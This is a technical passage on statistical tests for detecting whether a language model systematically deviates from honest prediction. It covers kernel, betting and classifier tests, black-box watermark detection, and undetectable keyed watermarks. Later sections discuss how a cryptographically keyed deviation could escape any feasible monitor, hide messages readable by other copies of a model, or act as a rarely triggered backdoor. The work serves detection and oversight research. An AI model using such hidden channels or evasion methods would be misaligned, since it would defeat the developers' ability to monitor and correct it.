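More importantly, the tester no longer has to guess m. They can calculate the average log-odds for each honest run and measure how much the runs vary in the suspected direction. If the model under test is honest and comes from the same recipe as 19 honest runs, each of the 20 models is equally likely to favor the company most, so the model under test has a 5% chance of doing so, whatever the shape of the distribution. The tester has to choose the direction before looking at the results, because searching many directions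 would eventually turn up one in which any honest model is the most extreme. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would require 999 honest runs, which is feasible only for small models.

This test fails if the references share an error that the model under test lacks. If all 19 were trained on older text, for example, they might all underrate a company that has since improved its products, and an unbiased newer model would then look biased. Averaging the references would not remove the shared error.

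A tester who suspects that every run of the recipe develops the same deviation could use a smaller or older model as the reference, on the grounds that it is too weak to contain an inner agent capable of strategic behavior. Such a reference is easier to trust but less accurate. If a weak model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer to a factual question and an honest strong model assigns 90%, the divergence is 0.37 nats, all of it due to the strong model's greater knowledge. The tester could not tell from this comparison whether the strong model would have assigned 91% without a deviation.

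A weak reference model is more useful where extra knowledge should make little difference. A tester could write pairs of contexts that are identical except for the company's name, and compare how much the name changes each model's predictions. Gaps in the weak model's general knowledge affect both contexts in a pair about equally, so most of their effect cancels. The remainder includes the effect of any real difference between the companies that only the strong model has learned. Invented company names would remove that effect, but also any deviation that only a real company's name triggers.

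## What if nobody knows what form the deviation takes?

A tester who doesn't suspect a specific deviation, such as favoritism toward one company, doesn't know which tokens to watch and has to look for any systematic difference from honest prediction, in any tokens and any contexts. Suppose at first that the tester knows the honest distribution in every context and sees only text the model has written.

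### Why the likelihood ratio no longer works

The log-likelihood ratio adds up log(d/h) over the tokens, so the tester needs to know d, the deviating distribution. The hypothesis "the model deviates by at least 0.001 nats per token" does not specify one. It is a composite alternative, meaning it covers many distributions, and each gives a different ratio for the same text. The minimum size is necessary because without it the alternative would include deviations too small for a test to detect reliably. Gauthier and colleagues set a minimum for the games they monitor for this reason.

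If the tester chooses whichever d fits the text best, with no limits on d, the best fit gives a probability of 1 to every token that appeared. It would fit an honest model's text just as well, so a good fit isn't evidence of a deviation. A less extreme version uses the observed frequencies of whole answers as d. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tried this version, which was among the weakest of the tests it compared that used the honest model's probabilities.

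### The square-root cost

A better approach is to measure many directions at once. Suppose the deviation could be any combination of m independent directions. For each direction, the tester adds up a score over the text and standardizes the total to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for an honest model.

A deviation shifts the means of these totals. If the tester knew the right direction, its total would shift by √(2ne), as in the best possible test. When the deviation combines several directions, the squares of the separate shifts still add up to 2ne, but the tester doesn't know how they are divided. They can therefore square all m totals and add the squares together. For large m, the sum has:

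- a mean of m and a standard deviation of √(2m) if the model is honest;
- a mean of m + 2ne and a slightly larger standard deviation if it is deviating.

For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the shift of 2ne must be about 2.5 times √(2m), which gives

n ≈ 1.8 √m / e

The formula is too low when m is small, so the table uses a more exact calculation.

| What the tester knows | Tokens needed, e = 0.001 | Tokens needed, e = 0.0002 |
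|---|---|---|
| The exact direction | 3,100 | 15,500 |
| Some combination of 100 directions | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Some combination of 10,000 directions | 180,000 | 890,000 |
| Some combination of 1 million directions | 1.8 million | 8.8 million |

With 10,000 possible directions, the tester needs nearly 60 times as much text as someone who knows the right one.

### Identity testing

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called identity testing, which is to decide whether samples come from a known distribution or from one at least a distance ε away. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) gives the classical number of samples needed for k possible outcomes as √k/ε², up to a constant factor. The distance ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. For example,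 it is 0.01 when the probabilities of two outcomes change from 50% each to 51% and 49%. KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift like this, so √k/ε² is the same rule as √m/e.

Counting repeats shows where the square root comes from. If an honest model chooses among k equally likely outcomes, n samples contain about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/k. Any departure from equal probabilities increases the expected number of matches by a proportion of about 2e. Comparing this increase with the chance variation in the number of matches again gives 1.8√k/e samples. The tester doesn't need to know which outcomes gained probability, and most outcomes need not appear in the sample.

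Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, explain that the cost is lower when a few outcomes have most of the probability. Roughly, √k is replaced by

( Σ p^(2/3) )^(3/2)

where p is the honest probability of each outcome. This is 317 if all 100,278 tokens in OLMo's vocabulary are equally likely, but only 3.6 if the choice is among 13 equally likely tokens.

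They also warn that no fixed number of samples is enough to detect every deviation of a given KL divergence. Suppose honest prediction gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the model gives it a probability of 10⁻⁵. The divergence is then 0.0022 nats, and the 3.1/e rule would require about 1,400 samples. But the tester needs about 160,000 samples for an 80% chance of seeing the token even once.

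### Why text is harder

These results assume that the same distribution produces every sample. If each sample is a whole passage, the number of possible outcomes is enormous. Gao and colleagues put the number of possible 50-token answers to 25 prompts at about 5 × 10²⁵⁶, the square root of which is still about 10¹²⁸. Agarwal and colleagues extend identity testing to strings of any length by ignoring very long, improbable ones, but the number of samples needed still depends on how many strings remain.

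Testing token by token has a different problem because long contexts almost never repeat in ordinary text. Suppose each context has two possible next tokens, each with an honest probability of 50%. The model raises one of them to 51%, but which one varies at random from context to context. A tester who sees one token from each context is equally likely to see either token, just as with an honest model, and more text does not help. Averaged over all possible patterns of favored tokens, the power of any test equals its false-positive rate.

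Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove a related result for a tester who has samples from two sources and doesn't know either distribution. Suppose contexts vary continuously, so that none occurs twice. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below a set limit for every possible honest distribution, its chance of detecting any deviation is also no higher than that limit. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that tests can work when the conditioning variable is discrete. In practice, these tests still need contexts that recur.

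A tester who can choose the prompts can repeat them. If each context has two equally likely next tokens, sampling one token about 18 times in each of 10,000 contexts takes 180,000 tokens and can detect an average deviation of 0.001 nats, even if its direction differs in every context. With only two samples per context, detecting the same deviation would take about 3.1 million tokens, because two samples give only one pair to compare. Neither test covers contexts the tester didn't include.

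The tester can instead assume that the deviation is similar across contexts, and so combine evidence from all of them. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that records how highly a reference model ranks each token the tested model produces. The test can detect a general tendency to choose less likely tokens, but not a deviation unrelated to rank. A simple word count combines the evidence even further, and misses any deviation that raises a word in some contexts and lowers it equally in others.

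A less drastic option is to combine only similar contexts. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) study tests that group similar contexts and shuffle the data within each group. They prove that even groups of two lose at most a constant factor in power, provided the distributions change smoothly from one context to the next. That condition is doubtful for language, since adding "not" can reverse a prediction. The practical methods below avoid this problem by sending identical prompts to both models.

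### Comparing samples with a kernel

Model Equality Testing compares answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, with up to 50 tokens per answer, for a total of at most about 12,500 tokens per source.

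The test needs a kernel, a measure of how similar two answers are. The most successful kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic is the sum of the average similarity within each source's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sources' answers. It should be close to zero if the sources are the same. To set the threshold, the researchers simulated the statistic 1,000 times using only answers from the trusted copy.

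At a 5% false-positive rate, the median power across the altered models was 77.4%, but power varied widely from model to model. The watermarked copies in the table add 2.5 to the logits of a secretly chosen set of tokens.

| Model | Power, 4-bit copy | Power, 8-bit copy | Power, watermarked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
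| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

If these 8-bit copies deviated by about 0.001 nats per token, as llama.cpp's copy of Llama 3 8B did, the 12,500 tokens contained about 12.5 nats of evidence, enough for the best possible test to detect the deviation almost every time. The comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues used a different quantization method, but it suggests that the kernel misses much of the evidence.

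The kernel works well for changes that affect many tokens, such as replacing the model. It detected every swap between models from different families, even when it compared characters instead of tokens. It also detected the change from 42 steps of ordinary further training more than half the time, including when the training data was code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

However, the kernel measures only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose an honest model writes "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half. A model that wrote "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" equally often would have the same frequencies at every position, so the test could never distinguish the two models. A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole answers would detect any difference with enough samples. But 50-token answers rarely repeat, and this kernel's power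 on the mixed-language Wikipedia prompts was only 4 to 5%.

### Betting on a behavior score

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, reduce each answer to a single number, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They send the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and bet against the hypothesis that the scores have the same distribution. After each prompt, the bettor's money is multiplied by

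1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(current model's score)

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to make the money grow as fast as possible. If the two distributions are the same, the two φ terms cancel on average whatever the network has learned, so the bet is fair. As with a bet on a known deviation, the tester can check after every prompt and report a change once the money has grown 20-fold.

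A fair bet controls false positives, but the detection time depends on how well the network bets. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) gives the average detection time for a bet based on the likelihood ratio as about log(b)/μ, where b is the target and μ is the average growth in the log of the money per observation. In the best case μ equals e, but a network that is still learning the deviation will have a lower μ. The detection time also depends on the size of the bet. Gauthier and colleagues divide the money among bets of every size, and prove that not knowing the size of the deviation then adds only a logarithmic term to their bound on the detection time.

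Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the betting test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. False positives stayed below 5%. Repeating a standard fixed-sample test after every batch produced false alarms in two of 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test produced at most one. These counts are too small to show much, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it.

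The tester can also allow for small changes by dividing each multiplier by exp(t), where t is the largest distance they will tolerate. The distance between the two sets of scores is the greatest average difference that a network of the chosen type could detect between them.

Using one score greatly reduces the number of directions to search, so the test works well when the deviation affects the chosen behavior. The test misses any deviation that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. A toxicity score would probably not reveal favoritism toward a company, and nobody has a reliable score for deception. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only on rare inputs.

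### Training a classifier

A tester who doesn't know what form the deviation takes can train a classifier to detect it. They label passages by source, train the classifier on half of them, and check whether it identifies the source of the remaining passages more than 50% of the time. The test needs separate passages because a large classifier could memorize the ones it was trained on.

Even the best possible classifier would not be very accurate on short passages. With a deviation of 0.001 nats per token, a 100-token passage contains 0.1 nats of evidence, and the classifier would be right about 59% of the time. It would take about 200 passages to confirm that this is better than guessing.

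Learning the pattern takes a lot of text. Suppose again that the deviation could be any combination of m directions and that the tester knows the honest distribution. A simple classifier can estimate the shift in each direction from half the text, then use those estimates as weights when adding up the results on the other half. By the same approximation as before, this takes about 2.5√m/e tokens in total. With m = 10,000 and e = 0.001, that is 250,000 tokens, compared with 180,000 for the sum of squares. A classifier does better only if its design or earlier training makes it try the right directions first. For example, one built from a language model might quickly detect a consistent political slant.

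Classifiers can detect combinations of words that a position-by-position kernel misses, but they need patterns that recur often enough to learn. They are likely to miss deviations that are rare or that look random without a secret key. A classifier may also fail to learn a deviation because it had too little data. When Richter and colleagues trained their network on more toxicity scores, the measured distance between Llama 3 and two of its altered versions kept rising until the researchers ran out of prompts.

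All three methods test for any difference between two sources, so they work poorly with a separately trained reference, just as direct comparisons of probabilities do.

### The price of trying many tests

A tester may try several kernels, scores and classifiers. If they run 20 independent tests on an honest model, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would use 0.25%. It also works when the tests are not independent.

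Testing many possible directions requires a modest number of extra tokens, because the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests. If the tester lists 10,000 exact directions in advance and the deviation follows one of them, each test needs a false-positive rate of one in 200,000. This requires about 13.8/e tokens, compared with 3.1/e for a single test. When e is 0.001 nats, that is 13,800 tokens. A list of a million directions would require 19,000.

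In a betting test, the tester can divide one unit of money equally among 10,000 bets, each on a different form of deviation. The bet on the correct form starts with 0.0001 units and must grow 200,000-fold to reach the threshold of 20, which takes about 12.2/e tokens on average. Gauthier and colleagues use an equivalent rule, raising the threshold in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

Testing a list of candidate deviations takes far fewer tokens than the 180,000 needed to cover every combination of 10,000 directions, but it works well only if the actual deviation closely matches one on the list. The tester must also count every test they considered after looking at the data, including those they didn't report.

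### What a null result means

When a test finds no deviation, the result is evidence against only those deviations that the test had the power to detect. Suppose a test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power against a certain deviation. An honest model passes 95% of the time and a model with that deviation passes 20% of the time, so a pass reduces the odds of the deviation to about a fifth (0.20/0.95) of what they were. With 8% power, a pass reduces the odds by only about 3%.

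Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11, using a 1% false-positive rate and a Bonferroni correction where they used several sets of prompts. Seven of the nine services offering Llama 3 8B passed. In trials on known copies of that model, the same test flagged the 4-bit copy every time, the watermarked copy 12% of the time and the 8-bit copy never. Passing was therefore strong evidence that a service wasn't using 4-bit quantization, but no evidence that it wasn't using 8-bit quantization.

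The test's power also depends on the size of the deviation. The sum-of-squares test on 180,000 tokens has 80% power against 0.001 nats spread over 10,000 directions, but only about 13% against 0.0002 nats. It has no power against a deviation outside those directions. A tester who reports a null result should therefore state which deviations the test could have detected, and down to what size. They can measure this by adding known deviations to an honest model and counting how often the test detects them, although the result applies only to deviations like the ones they added.

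## Can a deviation that follows a secret key be found without the key?

Some developers add a watermark to their models' text, which is a shift in the models' predictions that lets the developers recognize the text later. A secret number, the key, determines which tokens gain probability in each context. Watermarks make good test cases because researchers can count how often a test finds them and know their exact form and size, which nobody knows for a deviation caused by a suspected inner agent.

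### What the key reveals

The simplest type is the red-green watermark. Before each token is generated, a program combines the key with the last one or few tokens and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into favored ("green") and unfavored ("red") tokens. It then adds a fixed amount, such as 2, to the logit of every green token.

Suppose the green tokens together had half the probability. Adding 2 to their logits multiplies their odds by 7.4, so their share rises to 88%. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats, and by the 3.1/e rule a tester with the key needs about ten such tokens. An exact calculation confirms that ten is about right, since a tester who reports a watermark when at least eight of ten tokens are green flags 5.5% of honest texts and 89% of watermarked ones. Predictable tokens provide much less evidence. If one token has an honest probability of 99% and the rest is split evenly between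 green and red, the divergence averages about 0.02 nats.

With the key, detecting the deviation is an ordinary hypothesis test. Huang (2026) works out the lowest possible miss rate and the number of tokens needed in *Large Language Models as Statistical Decision-Makers at Inference Time*, and extends the theory to tests that can stop at any time.

Most of the evidence disappears without the key, because the favored token varies with the context. If two tokens are equally likely, either could be the favored one, so each still has a probability of 50% when averaged over all keys.

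The cancellation is not exact when one token is much more likely than the other. An honest probability of 90% rises to 98.5% if the likely token is green and the other is red, and falls to 55% if the colors are reversed. The average is 77%, so a red-green watermark makes unlikely tokens somewhat more common overall. A tester who knew the honest probabilities could look for this increase.

Distortion-free watermarks remove even this trace. In one version, the key supplies a number u between 0 and 1 for each position, and the program chooses the first of two tokens if u is no greater than that token's honest probability. Over all possible values of u, each token appears with exactly its honest probability, but for any one value the choice is fixed. A tester without the key can therefore only find either type of watermark by returning to situations in which the key has the same effect.

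### Tests for three families of watermark

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each of three families of watermarks. The tester controls only the prompt and sees only the text of the answer.

For red-green watermarks, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence starts with a phrase such as "I bought" and ends with a digit repeated several times. The digits are the last tokens before the answer, so they determine which fruits are green, while the opening phrase has no effect on the colors. The test then goes as follows:

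1. Use ten opening phrases and nine digits, and collect 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations.
2. In each combination, calculate the log-odds of the most common fruit.
3. Flag combinations whose log-odds are unusually high or low.
4. For each digit, count how many of the ten phrases were flagged in the same direction.
5. Subtract the smallest of these nine counts from the largest to get the test statistic.
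6. Shuffle the 90 log-odds 10,000 times to see how often chance gives a statistic as large.

A watermark makes the model favor or avoid the fruit after certain digits, whatever the opening phrase.

The second family, fixed-sampling watermarks, is distortion-free. The key is a list of random values, and each answer starts at a random place in the list and uses the values in order. For a given prompt, each starting place always gives the same answer, so a list of 256 values allows at most 256 different answers. The tester sends "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the different 50-token continuations. An unwatermarked model should give 1,000. A watermarked model is expected to give about 251 with a list of 256 values and about 791 with a list of 2,048.

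Cache-augmented watermarks also aim to preserve the model's distribution. The key and the last few tokens determine the shift, but the program stores the contexts it has already used and samples from the original distribution if one recurs. The tester asks the model to write a random string and then choose between two fruits. They send this request 75 times, so that all the answers after the first come from the original distribution. They then send it another 75 times, clearing the memory before each request, and compare how often the model chose each fruit. A real tester would have to clear the memory by waiting, switching accounts or sending many other requests.

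| Watermark family | Queries | Cost | Detection rate | False positives on unwatermarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 9,000 | under $3 | 0–100% | 0–5% |
| Fixed-sampling | 1,000 | $0.28 | 100% | 0–10% |
| Cache-augmented | 150 | $0.10 | 56–100% | 1–10% |

All the rates in the table are for a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The red-green row covers six models with eight versions of the watermark each. The test detected the watermark every time in 38 of the 48 cases, but on Qwen2 7B it missed two of the eight versions every time. On Llama 2 13B, with half the vocabulary green and 2 added to the logits, as in the example above, it detected the watermark 54% of the time, but only 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the key, about ten suitable tokens would have been enough to detect it.

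The other two rows cover seven models. The red-green row leaves out one of them, Yi 1.5 9B, because its published detection rates conflict. For three versions of the watermark, the test detects 0% of watermarked texts at a 5% false-positive rate but 100% at the stricter 1%. The published p-values suggest that the test works well on this model.

A successful test also reveals some of the watermark's settings. The researchers estimated the length of a 2,048-value key from the number of different answers, and their estimates ranged from 1,831 to 2,107 depending on the model. The red-green test also detected SynthID-Text, a more complicated watermark from Google DeepMind, when the researchers added that watermark to an open model.

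None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. This is evidence against watermarks from the three families tested, at roughly the strengths tested, but it provides little evidence about other designs.

### Tests that cover more schemes, and ways to defeat them

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, use one method to detect many types of watermark. They ask a model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" and then answer a question, such as naming a country with a large population. Changing the string changes which countries the watermark favors. They measure that change on two similar questions and compare the two changes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.02 to 0.05 for four unwatermarked models and 0.33 to 0.53 for a standard red-green watermark. A fixed string does not work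 for fixed-sampling watermarks, so they ask the model to begin with a few randomly chosen words. Answers that begin with the same words probably started at the same place in the key.

Both this method and the red-green test work without the honest probabilities, using only a change that should make no difference to an honest model. But an honest model may have biases of its own, such as choosing "apples" slightly more often after a 7. These are small next to a logit shift of 2, but they could easily be larger than a shift of 0.001 nats.

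A developer can make such tests harder by using several keys and choosing one at random for each answer, as Liu and colleagues propose. With k keys, the average shift in any one context falls by a factor of about √k, so its KL divergence falls by a factor of about k and the tester needs roughly k times as many samples. Someone who holds all the keys can try each one, and the extra tokens this requires grow only in proportion to log k. Using three keys did not stop the red-green test of Gloaguen and colleagues. Randomly switching off the watermark for 5% of tokens hid a 2,048-value key from their fixed-sampling test. Only 8% of 50-token answers would have the watermark on for every token, so few answers repeat exactly.

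More recently, *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presented TTP-Detect, which lets an outside auditor test an individual text for a watermark without the key. It uses a second model to amplify the signal and measures how well the text matches the distribution of watermarked text. This works when the auditor knows that a provider uses a watermark and can collect examples, but a tester looking for an inner agent has no examples known to contain the deviation.

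### A watermark that no feasible test can find

All the tests so far rely on repetition that a better scheme can avoid. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. The tester may send any prompts, choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and also query the original model.

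Their scheme uses a pseudorandom function. This is a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random numbers. Such functions exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers commonly make this assumption. The scheme treats text as a string of bits and works as follows:

1. Sample bits honestly, and keep a running total of how improbable they were, in bits.
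2. When the total reaches a set threshold, such as 128, store everything written so far as a label for this answer.
3. For each later bit, apply the pseudorandom function to the label and the position to get a number u between 0 and 1.
4. Write a 1 if u is no greater than the honest probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

The label makes each answer use different random numbers. Christ and colleagues prove that the chance that a new label repeats an earlier one is at most the number of earlier answers divided by 2 to the power of the threshold. After a million answers with a threshold of 128, this bound is about 3 in 10³³. As long as no label repeats, the choices look freshly random to the tester.

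Someone with the key can try each possible label and check whether the later bits match the function's numbers. A match is very strong evidence, because the key and the label determine every bit after the label. The honest model would have produced the same token with its usual probability, so the average log-likelihood ratio per token equals the entropy. On the stories that Zhong and colleagues measured, where the loss was 2.56 nats per token, the divergence would be about eight times that of the red-green example. The label would take up about the first 35 tokens.

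### Enough evidence, but no feasible test

Text can contain evidence of a watermark even when no feasible test can find it. A tester with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possible key. Christ and colleagues prove that this would work with a number of queries roughly proportional to the key length. If every answer carries the watermark and the key has 128 bits, their formula gives 2,560 queries. But checking all 2¹²⁸ keys would take about ten trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second.

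The red-green example shows the same gap in tokens. Suppose a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key chooses the green tokens from the whole preceding context, and the green tokens always have half the honest probability. A tester who knows the key needs about ten tokens. A tester who tries every key needs about 300, because the threshold must be strict enough that no wrong key is likely to fit by chance. Trying every key also raises the number of calculations by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

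A given KL divergence therefore sets a minimum number of tokens for any test, but a feasible test may need many more. This minimum cannot support a claim that a tester would have noticed a deviation of a certain size unless the tester also has a practical way to find that kind of deviation.

The result depends on the key being short. If the favored tokens were truly random, even unlimited computing power would not help a tester who sees each context once. A short key leaves enough regularity to identify the pattern in principle, but the pseudorandom function makes that regularity computationally infeasible to find.

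### Pseudorandom codes

In the undetectable scheme above, changing a few words in the label stops the detector from working. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) solves this problem with codewords that contain hidden redundancy but look random to anyone without the key. Each answer uses a new codeword in place of the random bits that normally choose the tokens.

In their main construction, the key is a list of small sets of positions in the codeword. At first, the bits in each set add up to an even number. The program then flips some bits at random, so each sum is only slightly more likely to be even than odd.

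Suppose a codeword has 32,768 bits, each set contains 15 positions, and 10% of the bits are flipped. The bits in a set then have an even sum 51.8% of the time instead of 50%. With about as many sets as bits, that excess is around six standard deviations, so a tester with the key can detect it easily. A tester without the key would have to choose from about 4 × 10⁵⁵ possible sets of 15 positions. If each set had only three positions, there would be about six trillion possible sets, and a computer could search them all.

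Christ and Gunn prove that their codes look random to any efficient tester if certain problems are hard enough. The main one is learning parity with noise, in which a computer must distinguish slightly corrupted sums of bits from random bits. Under these assumptions, they build an undetectable watermark that survives random changes to any fixed fraction of the bits below one half. A reviewer pointed out that one of their original assumptions was false for the settings they had used, so they had to change the settings.

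Practical versions have been weaker than the theory. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that can detect such a watermark with about four million operations. One attack recovers part of the secret key from a public key that lets others create codewords, but a tester looking for an inner agent would have no public key. Another exploits weak keys, which occur nearly every time when the sets have only three or four positions. Larger sets and a better way of generating keys would block these two attacks.

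*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) also finds limits in the other known constructions. A tester can break one by comparing pairs of positions across many codewords. Another looks random only to testers with limited memory, and a third tolerates too few errors for practical use. These results show that particular designs fail, but they do not provide a general method for finding keyed deviations.

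### The need for entropy

An undetectable watermark needs text with a lot of randomness. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, any change to that answer is visible. Christ and colleagues extend this to answers with a small amount of randomness. An answer that required 10 bits of randomness has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and no more than 1,024 answers can be that likely or likelier. A tester can repeat the question many thousands of times and measure how often each one appears. The number of repetitions grows exponentially with the number of bits, so the method soon becomes impractical as answers get longer.

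*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) likewise treats some entropy as necessary for a watermark that is both undetectable and hard to remove. Wang and colleagues applied Christ and Gunn's scheme to a DeepSeek language model. At reasonable text quality, the tokens had so little entropy that the original detector could not find the watermark even with the key.

A tester can therefore find a keyed deviation in yes-or-no answers by repeating the questions, if they know how often the model would answer yes without the deviation. Such a deviation is much easier to hide in long essays and stories.

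### Repeating the model's own text

Christ and colleagues' scheme also depends on a program outside the network. The program records which tokens it has sampled in the current answer and does not treat text in the prompt as part of the label. An ordinary network receives only the context, so if a tester copies the first half of an answer and has the model continue from there, the network returns the same distribution as before. The tester can then sample the next token from that context as many times as necessary.

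Christ and colleagues use this kind of access to show that a user can remove any undetectable watermark. The user requests one token, adds it to the fixed start of the answer, and requests the next. Each token must follow the honest distribution almost exactly, since otherwise repeated sampling would reveal the difference. The same argument limits how far a network's own next-token distributions can deviate without being detected. If they are all almost exactly honest, so is the text the network produces. Otherwise, a tester who can repeat the contexts and query an honest copy can find the difference with a feasible number of samples.

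A developer who can compare the model's full probabilities with those of a copy that doesn't deviate can detect the deviation without repetition, even if a key determined its direction.

Both methods need an accurate honest reference. If the reference is a separate training run, a tester must know the deviation's direction to average out the ordinary differences between runs, and that direction is hidden from anyone without the key. Keeping the key secret therefore protects a deviation mainly from testers who see only ordinary text or who lack a close reference.

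### Would training produce a keyed deviation?

There is no evidence that gradient descent has produced a cryptographically keyed deviation in an inner agent. People designed the watermarks in the experiments above, and most ran as programs outside the network. The arguments for and against this possibility rest on theory and indirect evidence.

A network might not need a separate key, because its parameters could serve as one. Without anyone having designed it, a deviation might depend on features the network computes from the context, in a way that looks random from outside. All copies of a model share the same parameters, so one copy could in principle recognize the pattern in another's text. Christ and Gunn prove that pseudorandom codes can also carry hidden messages in text with enough entropy. An inner agent that understood how developers test models might find such a channel useful.

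Training can also teach a network simple keyed patterns. Gloaguen and colleagues mention work that trains a new model on the output of a watermarked one. A red-green pattern that depends only on the previous token affects which tokens tend to follow others, and language models learn such regularities easily. Learning the pattern lowers the loss in that case because the watermarked training text contains it, whereas ordinary human text does not.

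A strong pattern would also be hard to learn from examples. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) shows that a class of functions that no efficient method can learn from noisy examples can serve as a weak kind of pseudorandom function. The functions best suited to hiding a deviation are therefore ones that a network could not learn from text during training, so it would have to develop one for some other reason.

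Training would also tend to remove the deviation without needing to search for the key, because gradient descent adjusts the same parameters that compute the pattern. Suppose one of them controls the pattern's strength. If the pattern is unrelated to the honest model's errors, it raises the expected loss by e whichever tokens it favors, so weakening it lowers the loss on average. For a deviation of 0.0002 nats per token, about 15,500 tokens contain enough evidence to show this reliably, and a model like Chinchilla trains on 1.4 trillion. Training could still fail to remove the deviation if the pattern shared its parameters with useful calculations, or if it appeared only in contexts that the training text never covers.

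A further objection is that a deviation can influence only someone who has the key, such as another copy of the model, if no efficient test can detect it without the key. Christ and Gunn point out that an undetectable watermark causes no observable change in any measure of quality that a computer can calculate efficiently. The same reasoning applies to other effects. If a deviation made readers noticeably more likely to buy a product, and a computer could simulate or record their choices, counting the purchases would be a test for it.

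The key might instead determine when the model deviates, with the same harmful answer every time. Such a deviation could affect any reader, but only in the rare contexts that trigger it. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors of this kind in neural networks. That work shows that someone who controls the training can build such a backdoor, but not whether ordinary training would ever produce one without anyone intending it.

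## How large must a deviation be to do harm?

A test that rules out deviations above a certain size is useful only if harmful deviations are at least that large. The size needed to do harm depends on the kind of harm. A model could make one unlikely event much more likely, or it could slightly shift a choice it makes millions of times. Either change could require very little KL divergence per token.

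### The least divergence an event requires

Take any event that depends on what the model writes. Suppose it has probability p if the model predicts honestly and q if it deviates. Whether the event happened is a yes-or-no answer, like the result of a statistical test, so the same limit applies:

total KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this bound to the probability that a model solves a mathematics problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the two-outcome divergence as the minimum needed to reverse a model's choice. By the formula, reversing a choice the model makes 90% of the time takes a divergence of at least 0.51 nats, and reversing one it makes 99% of the time takes at least 1.6 nats.

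| Honest probability | Deviating probability | Minimum total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.004 |
| One in a million | Two in a million | 0.0000004 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| One in a million | 10% | 1.1 |
| One in a million | 50% | 6.2 |
| One in a million | 99% | 13.6 |
| One in a billion | 50% | 9.7 |

Rarity gives only modest protection, because the minimum KL divergence needed to raise an event from probability p to a given level grows with the logarithm of 1/p. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the highest probability a rare action can reach under a fixed KL budget shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/p). With a budget of 0.1 nats, a deviation could raise a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2% and a one-in-a-trillion event to about 0.5%.

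The bound can also serve as a safety guarantee. If a developer could show that a model's total divergence from an honest copy was below 0.1 nats over all of its output, an event with a one-in-a-million chance in the honest copy could have at most a 1.2% chance in the model. But over a billion tokens, that means an average below 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. Of the three number formats that Wu and Xu measured, only FP32 had less numerical noise than that. The developer would also need a copy of the model known to be honest.

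### One decision in a million tokens

Suppose a model writes a million tokens and only one decision among them matters. An honest model takes the harmful option with probability one in a million, and the deviating model takes it half the time. The total divergence is 6.2 nats, or 0.0000062 nats per token. Applying the 3.1/e rule to that average gives an estimate of half a million tokens to detect the deviation.

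The rule fails here because it assumes that the evidence is spread over the text. Before the decision, the two models write identically distributed text, so the log-likelihood ratio stays at zero. At the decision, the ratio jumps to +13.1 nats if the model takes the harmful option. If the model takes the harmless one, it falls to −0.7 nats, which is weak evidence of honesty.

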